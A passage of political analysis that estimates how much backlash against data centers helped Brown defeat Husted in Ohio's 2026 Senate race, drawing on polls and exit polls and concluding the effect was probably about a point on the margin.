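Navigator's survey gives this idea some support. Sixty-seven percent of Ohioans said they would be concerned about an official who let big technology companies build data centers "with no restrictions", and 62 percent said the same of one who let utilities raise rates. The first question is loaded, since hardly anyone favors no restrictions, and Husted did not propose that. But the answers suggest that many Ohioans were ready to judge a politician by his dealings with the industry.

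The same reasoning limits how much of Husted's defeat data centers can explain. If they worked mainly as an example of high bills and corporate favors, Brown had other examples. The FirstEnergy utility scandal also combined corruption with higher electricity bills, and health care gave Democrats an equally large advantage in the *New York Times*/Siena poll. Without data centers, Brown would have spent the money on one of these subjects and probably won many of the same votes. The effect of the issue is only the votes it gained him beyond those his next-best argument would have won.

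The Talking Points Memo article *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), first published by *The Conversation*, makes a modest claim in its title that is probably correct for Ohio. An effect of about a point on the margin would fit the polls, the exit polls and the comparison with other states. To have decided the race, data centers would have had to shift the margin by nearly five points, on top of the effects of Trump's unpopularity, high prices and the advantage Brown already had in 2024. That is unlikely, but it can't be ruled out because none of the polls measured the effect directly.
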